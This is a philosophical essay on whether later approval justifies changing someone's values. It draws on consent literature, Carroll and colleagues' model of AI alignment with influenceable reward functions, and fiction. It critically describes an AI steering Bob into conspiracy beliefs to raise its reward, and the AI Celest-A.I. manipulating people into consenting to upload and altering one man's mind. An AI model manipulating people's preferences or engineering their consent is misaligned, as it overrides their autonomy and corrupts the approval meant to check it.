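An avatar who has stopped arguing with Mercen could still change his mind by force and wait for him to thank her. Something like this happens to Grant in *The Adventure*. Soon after he is revived, he demands full control over his own mind. His granddaughter, who has made herself far more intelligent than an ordinary human, warns him that this is almost certainly very dangerous, but he insists. He sensibly starts by making himself a little more cautious, to avoid doing anything rash. The added caution makes him notice more dangers, so he raises it again. When his granddaughter next visits, he is shivering inside giant robot armour in a fortress hundreds of kilometres long, and all of the fortress's weapons fire at her.

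She resets his personality. Grant is furious that she overwrote his emotions and asks who gave her permission. She replies that most moral systems agree it was for his own good, and that the contract he signed to have his body frozen allows it. Simulations of his past self concluded that he would have wanted it, and about 98% of their society's subcultures would accept it. In a few more hours, nothing recognisably human would have been left of him. Finally, she says she will get "retroactive permission" from him, meaning that he is about to confirm she did the right thing, and after a while he does.

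The simulations have the same weaknesses as other extrapolated values, and the subcultures can't consent for Grant. The contract would be a good answer if he had understood it that way when he signed. The retroactive permission relies on a different argument:

1. An intervention doesn't wrong a person who approves of it afterwards, knowing what happened.
2. Anyone with good reason to expect this approval may therefore go ahead.
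3. Grant's granddaughter had good reason to expect his approval.
4. So she was entitled to reset him.

The first two premises would also permit the Authority to slip Mercen the pill that makes him content, since he would probably approve afterwards. If the reset was right and the pill would be wrong, something besides later approval has to explain the difference.

### Consent after the fact

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argues that later consent can justify coercing people for their own good. Such coercion seems to violate their right to be left alone, but people can give up a right by consenting. In Carter's view, they can consent after the coercion, and they needn't say anything as long as they would consent if asked. She claims more generally that a condition based on consent is both necessary and sufficient to justify paternalism.

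Later consent doesn't seem necessary to justify stopping someone, even in Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, which seems to support her. If there is no time to warn him, we may grab him, and he will almost certainly agree that we were right once he hears about the bridge. But The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that he might condemn us instead, perhaps because he knew about the danger and wanted to take the risk. It would then be wrong to stop him again, but it wouldn't have been wrong to stop him before we knew.

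Later approval doesn't seem sufficient either, because an intervention can produce the approval meant to justify it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who considers using shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist can say that the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but she will be glad only because he will have treated her. That explains her approval without giving any reason for the treatment.

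Suppose the Authority gives Mercen the pill in the morning and Agnes slips him an antidote at lunch. He approves of the pill until lunch and of the antidote afterwards. If later approval were enough to justify changing someone, the Authority and Agnes would both have acted permissibly, and the Authority could permissibly give him the pill again.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that an opinion people held before brainwashing counts for more than one the brainwashing produced. This rule protects Mercen and would protect Beth, whose dean had brainwashers teach her to love overwork. It doesn't help with small children, who may have had no earlier opinion. Chwang says that for them we have to distinguish good causes of later consent from bad ones, but he doesn't say exactly how.

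Chwang also distinguishes consenting to something from being glad it happened. Suppose a prankster throws my bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. I may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for my ruined belongings. For Chwang, I consent only if I don't mind what he did, in the sense that I give up any claim against him. Chwang sees nothing mysterious in consenting after the event, and compares it to a bank lending money today because the borrower will repay it later.

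But requiring consent beforehand also lets people prevent what they don't want. A surgeon can't operate if the patient refuses, whereas Grant's granddaughter would already have reset him by the time he could refuse retroactive permission. He would have been left with only a complaint and perhaps a claim to compensation, which is worth little where everything is free. Chwang himself accepts that in intimate matters such as sex, a refusal at the time may outweigh consent at any other time. Rewriting someone's deepest values seems at least as intimate.

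### Reasonable gladness about a bad choice

Later approval can mislead even when nobody has manipulated it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with a case where relying on later approval seems sensible. Harman expects to be glad tomorrow if she works on a paper instead of going to a film, so she concludes that she should work. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way, because she knows she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. Her gladness would be reasonable, but she should still wait until she is ready to be a mother.

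The girl's reasoning depends on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse at knowing or judging things, then I should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If I know that better evidence will convince me tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today, because the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom we love, and the girl does not yet have the particular child she will love as a mother.

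Later gladness is good evidence that a choice was right when the merits of the choice explain the gladness. Harman, for example, will be glad she worked because the paper will be better. Gladness is poor evidence when it comes from misleading information, from love for someone the choice has shaped, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. More intense gladness isn't better evidence either. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who only just copes and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of deciding against it, but she still shouldn't have it.

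Another of Harman's examples resembles Mercen's situation. She likes her tendency to challenge authority. Joining the Army Reserves would make her more respectful, and she would then value being respectful. She argues that expecting this change in her values isn't a good reason to join. Mercen could say the same about a treatment that would make him respect the Authority.

Howard thinks that future attitudes can still guide us if we consider what the person would feel under each option. She quotes an anecdote about an old French clown who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown may have been sincere, but his gladness may also have been sour grapes, since his father had left him few other lives to want. He would probably have been glad of unbroken legs too. Howard suggests that an intervention has real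 support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably have regretted going without it. Mercen's pill fails this test because he would also be glad if he never took it.

The test is awkward to apply to Grant, because within hours there would have been nobody left to regret anything. The best argument for resetting him is what he wanted beforehand. He had raised his caution to avoid dangerous changes that he couldn't undo, and the reset saved him from one. It also returned him to a mind he had already had, so he wasn't judging his granddaughter by values she had installed. But she had known that runaway paranoia was one of the more likely results, and she gave him the controls anyway. She could have asked him first whether she might reset him if he went mad.

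Grant also guesses that she would have handled a less honest man differently. If so, she chooses methods partly because she expects the person to approve of them afterwards. In a society full of such helpers, almost everyone would approve of how they had been treated, but their approval would mostly measure how well the helpers predicted people.

The sick children whom the Authority heals without asking are a much easier case. They presumably hated being ill, being healed didn't change the values they judged it by, and the Authority offered to make them ill again if they preferred.

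### Becoming someone else

Some choices are hard even for people choosing for themselves. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and you can't understand until you try. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way and also changes what you care about. You can't work out how much you would like being a vampire, because you have never been one, and your friends now judge by vampires' values. Paul suggests that you could instead choose based on whether you want to discover what you would become.

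Having a child is a common real example. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts that parenthood is so hard to imagine, and argues that a woman could in any case rely on what others tell her about its value. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may treat being glad their children exist as proof that they chose well. People who have moved to the heavens may make the same mistake. Mercen would learn more by asking them what they do all day and what they miss than by asking whether they are glad they moved.

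Even if Mercen can't know what he would be like afterwards, he is in a good position to say whether he wants to find out, because that depends on his present values. This is a reason to reject the argument, which the Authority might make, that someone wiser should decide for him.

### Promises to an earlier self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the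 older one can't release her from it.

This suggests that people's later values don't automatically cancel their earlier ones. But the young nobleman was only giving away land, and the peasants had something to gain from it. Suppose he had instead made his wife promise to have doctors restore his socialism whenever it faded. He could never have learned from experience that he had been wrong about anything important.

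Advance directives raise this conflict in medicine. They record what treatment people want if they later become unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. He thought doctors should follow it, because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would let a woman who enjoys her life die for the sake of values she no longer has.

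In 2016, a Dutch doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia and then gave her a lethal injection, while relatives held her because she had begun to move. She had asked for euthanasia in writing, but had also written that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020. Chwang considers a patient who asked for euthanasia when she was well, but who is now mildly senile and no longer wants to die. He admits that he has no firm view about such cases.

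A directive seems to have the most authority when the person who wrote it can no longer form any view about it, and the least when they understand it and refuse. Suppose Mercen writes that his friends must restore his old values if he ever becomes content with the Authority. If years of thought have changed his mind, they shouldn't hold him to it. If someone has drugged him, they should tell him so, show him what he wrote, and offer him an antidote. If they forced it on him, they would be relying on his later approval, just like whoever drugged him. Force would be easier to defend if the drug had left him unable to consider their offer, and then only for long enough to ask him what he wants.

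### A model of changing values

Most methods of aligning AI with human preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a model without this assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions, each action may change the state of the world, and a reward function scores what happens. In their version, an action may also change the person's outlook, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each outlook has its own reward function, so the total score is

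Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state at time t and aₜ is the action. We can't calculate this total until someone decides which θ should do the scoring at each moment.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Bob scores the first one at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further one at 100. Showing him three theories therefore scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 0. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him.

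Suppose the Authority is considering a treatment for Tove, who lives alone on an island.

| | Solitude | Community life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tove's present values | 10 | 2 |
| Her values after treatment | 1 | 12 |

If the Authority maximises her satisfaction as she feels it at the time, it treats her, because treatment scores 12 and leaving her alone scores 10. If it uses her present values, treatment scores only 2, so it leaves her alone. Requiring approval under both sets of values also protects her, because she rejects the change under her present ones. Her later approval can't settle the question, since under either set of values she prefers the life that goes with it.

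The comparison of 12 with 10 also assumes that one scale can measure both sets of values. If we halve all of Tove's post-treatment ratings, solitude falls to 0.5 and community life to 6. She would still rate community life twelve times as high as solitude, but 6 is less than the 10 from before treatment. Even if the Authority had a scale that worked across the change, the same reasoning would favour giving her a passion for gravel instead of community life, if she could be brought to rate gravel at 50.

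A long life makes this kind of reasoning more dangerous. Suppose the treatment gives Tove a miserable year, which she scores at −20, and then 12 a year. After 16 years, both lives total 160, and from then on the treated life is ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two outlooks and a one-way change between them. If the person's average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them. In a society that had also ended ageing, later satisfaction would eventually outweigh almost any temporary misery.

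Always using people's first values also has dangers. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his values, the AI will keep him a believer and convert him back if he ever recovers. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it after he has come to hate it.

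Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI might pursue. The table applies each to Tove, assuming she would keep her present values if nobody interfered.

| Objective | What it does with Tove | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time: use the values she has at each moment | Treats her | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final: use the values she ends up with | Treats her | Ignores everything she valued earlier |
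| Initial: use the values she starts with | Leaves her alone | Can lock in old values, or make her miserable serving them |
| Natural shifts: use the values she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her values improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time: satisfy her without altering how her values would develop | Leaves her alone | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
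| Myopic: look only one step ahead | Leaves her alone, if the treatment pays off later | Limits what the AI can do, and still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged: use one set of values as the correct one | Depends on which set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD: act only if every set of values she could have rates the result at least as high as inaction | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

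They find that each of the eight either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They also show that changing the story behind the numbers can reverse our judgement. Suppose the table described an addict, with the drug replacing solitude and a drug-free life replacing the community. Many of us would then want the change, although the numbers are the same.

The numbers don't measure whether people want to change. The addict, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, may long to be free of the drug, while Tove has no wish to become sociable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about changes in one's own preferences. Adding these would distinguish the two cases. It would also help with ordinary growth, which a strict rule of approval before and after may forbid. Suppose a man rates an evening of football at 8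 and opera at 3, but would reverse the ratings after a year of going to the opera with a friend. His present values reject the result, so the rule would forbid the friend from taking him. If the rule instead required that he accept each invitation knowing his tastes may change, the friend could take him without doing wrong.

Agreement of this kind has the same weakness as Mercen's imagined series of selves, each approving of the next. Children can't give such agreement, so for them we have to ask whether a change lets their judgement grow.

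Rules that compare an action with inaction also need a definition of inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to give in practice. The Authority changed Mercen's life merely by offering his students somewhere else to go, and leaving him alone now wouldn't restore the life he had before.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that follow proper deliberation, from changes that an AI system should perhaps ignore, and says we have to understand what caused a change to tell which kind it is. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we measure only how well a system satisfies expressed preferences, we can't tell whether it respects people or has won their compliance by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population,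 where the structure of social networks and differences between people also matter.

### Agreement by relentless inducement

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, shows how little agreement may mean when the persuader controls the circumstances in which people give it. An AI named Celest-A.I. exists to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She wants everyone to move permanently into a virtual world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, which requires destroying their human bodies. According to TV Tropes, she needs each person's consent, though not informed consent, and she may not coerce anyone directly but may arrange events so that they agree.

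Lars, who works for the company behind the game, cares about money and despises the ponies. Celest-A.I. gets him drunk, apparently by injecting him with alcohol while he drinks a virtual beer, and he agrees to move. He has a terrible month as a pony. When he learns she could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, he asks why she didn't make him want that. She stares at him, and he realises she has just done so. He asks her to change him, and afterwards he enjoys being a pony.

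Lars's second agreement passes a test that Grant's reset failed, because Lars asks for the change beforehand and is happy with it afterwards. But Celest-A.I. caused the misery he wanted to escape, and only she could end it. *MLP*, an essay about the cartoon and its fan fiction, reports that readers split fairly evenly over whether the story is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. Both reactions make sense, because the ponies' lives are mostly happy but the AI manipulated people into them.

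Her offers also become harder to refuse as more people accept them. People who do essential jobs leave, and Lars's money buys less and less. She can make staying on Earth worse for people without threatening them, by persuading their neighbours to leave. The last man on Earth holds out until he dies, so refusing is possible, but it is a lot to ask of anyone.

The Authority could benefit from Mercen's loneliness even though it hasn't set out to cause it. Before it accepts any request from him to be made content, it should try to give him real company on Old Earth. If he still wanted the treatment once he had people to talk to, his request would be much better evidence of what he values.

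Mercen could also protect himself with a milder version of the nobleman's document. It would require any request to change his deep values to wait a year, and he could cancel the request at any time. The same rule wouldn't have saved Lars, because he would have spent the year in a world that Celest-A.I. controlled, and she could have kept him miserable until the year ended. So Mercen would need to wait somewhere the Authority doesn't run, among people who gain nothing from his answer.
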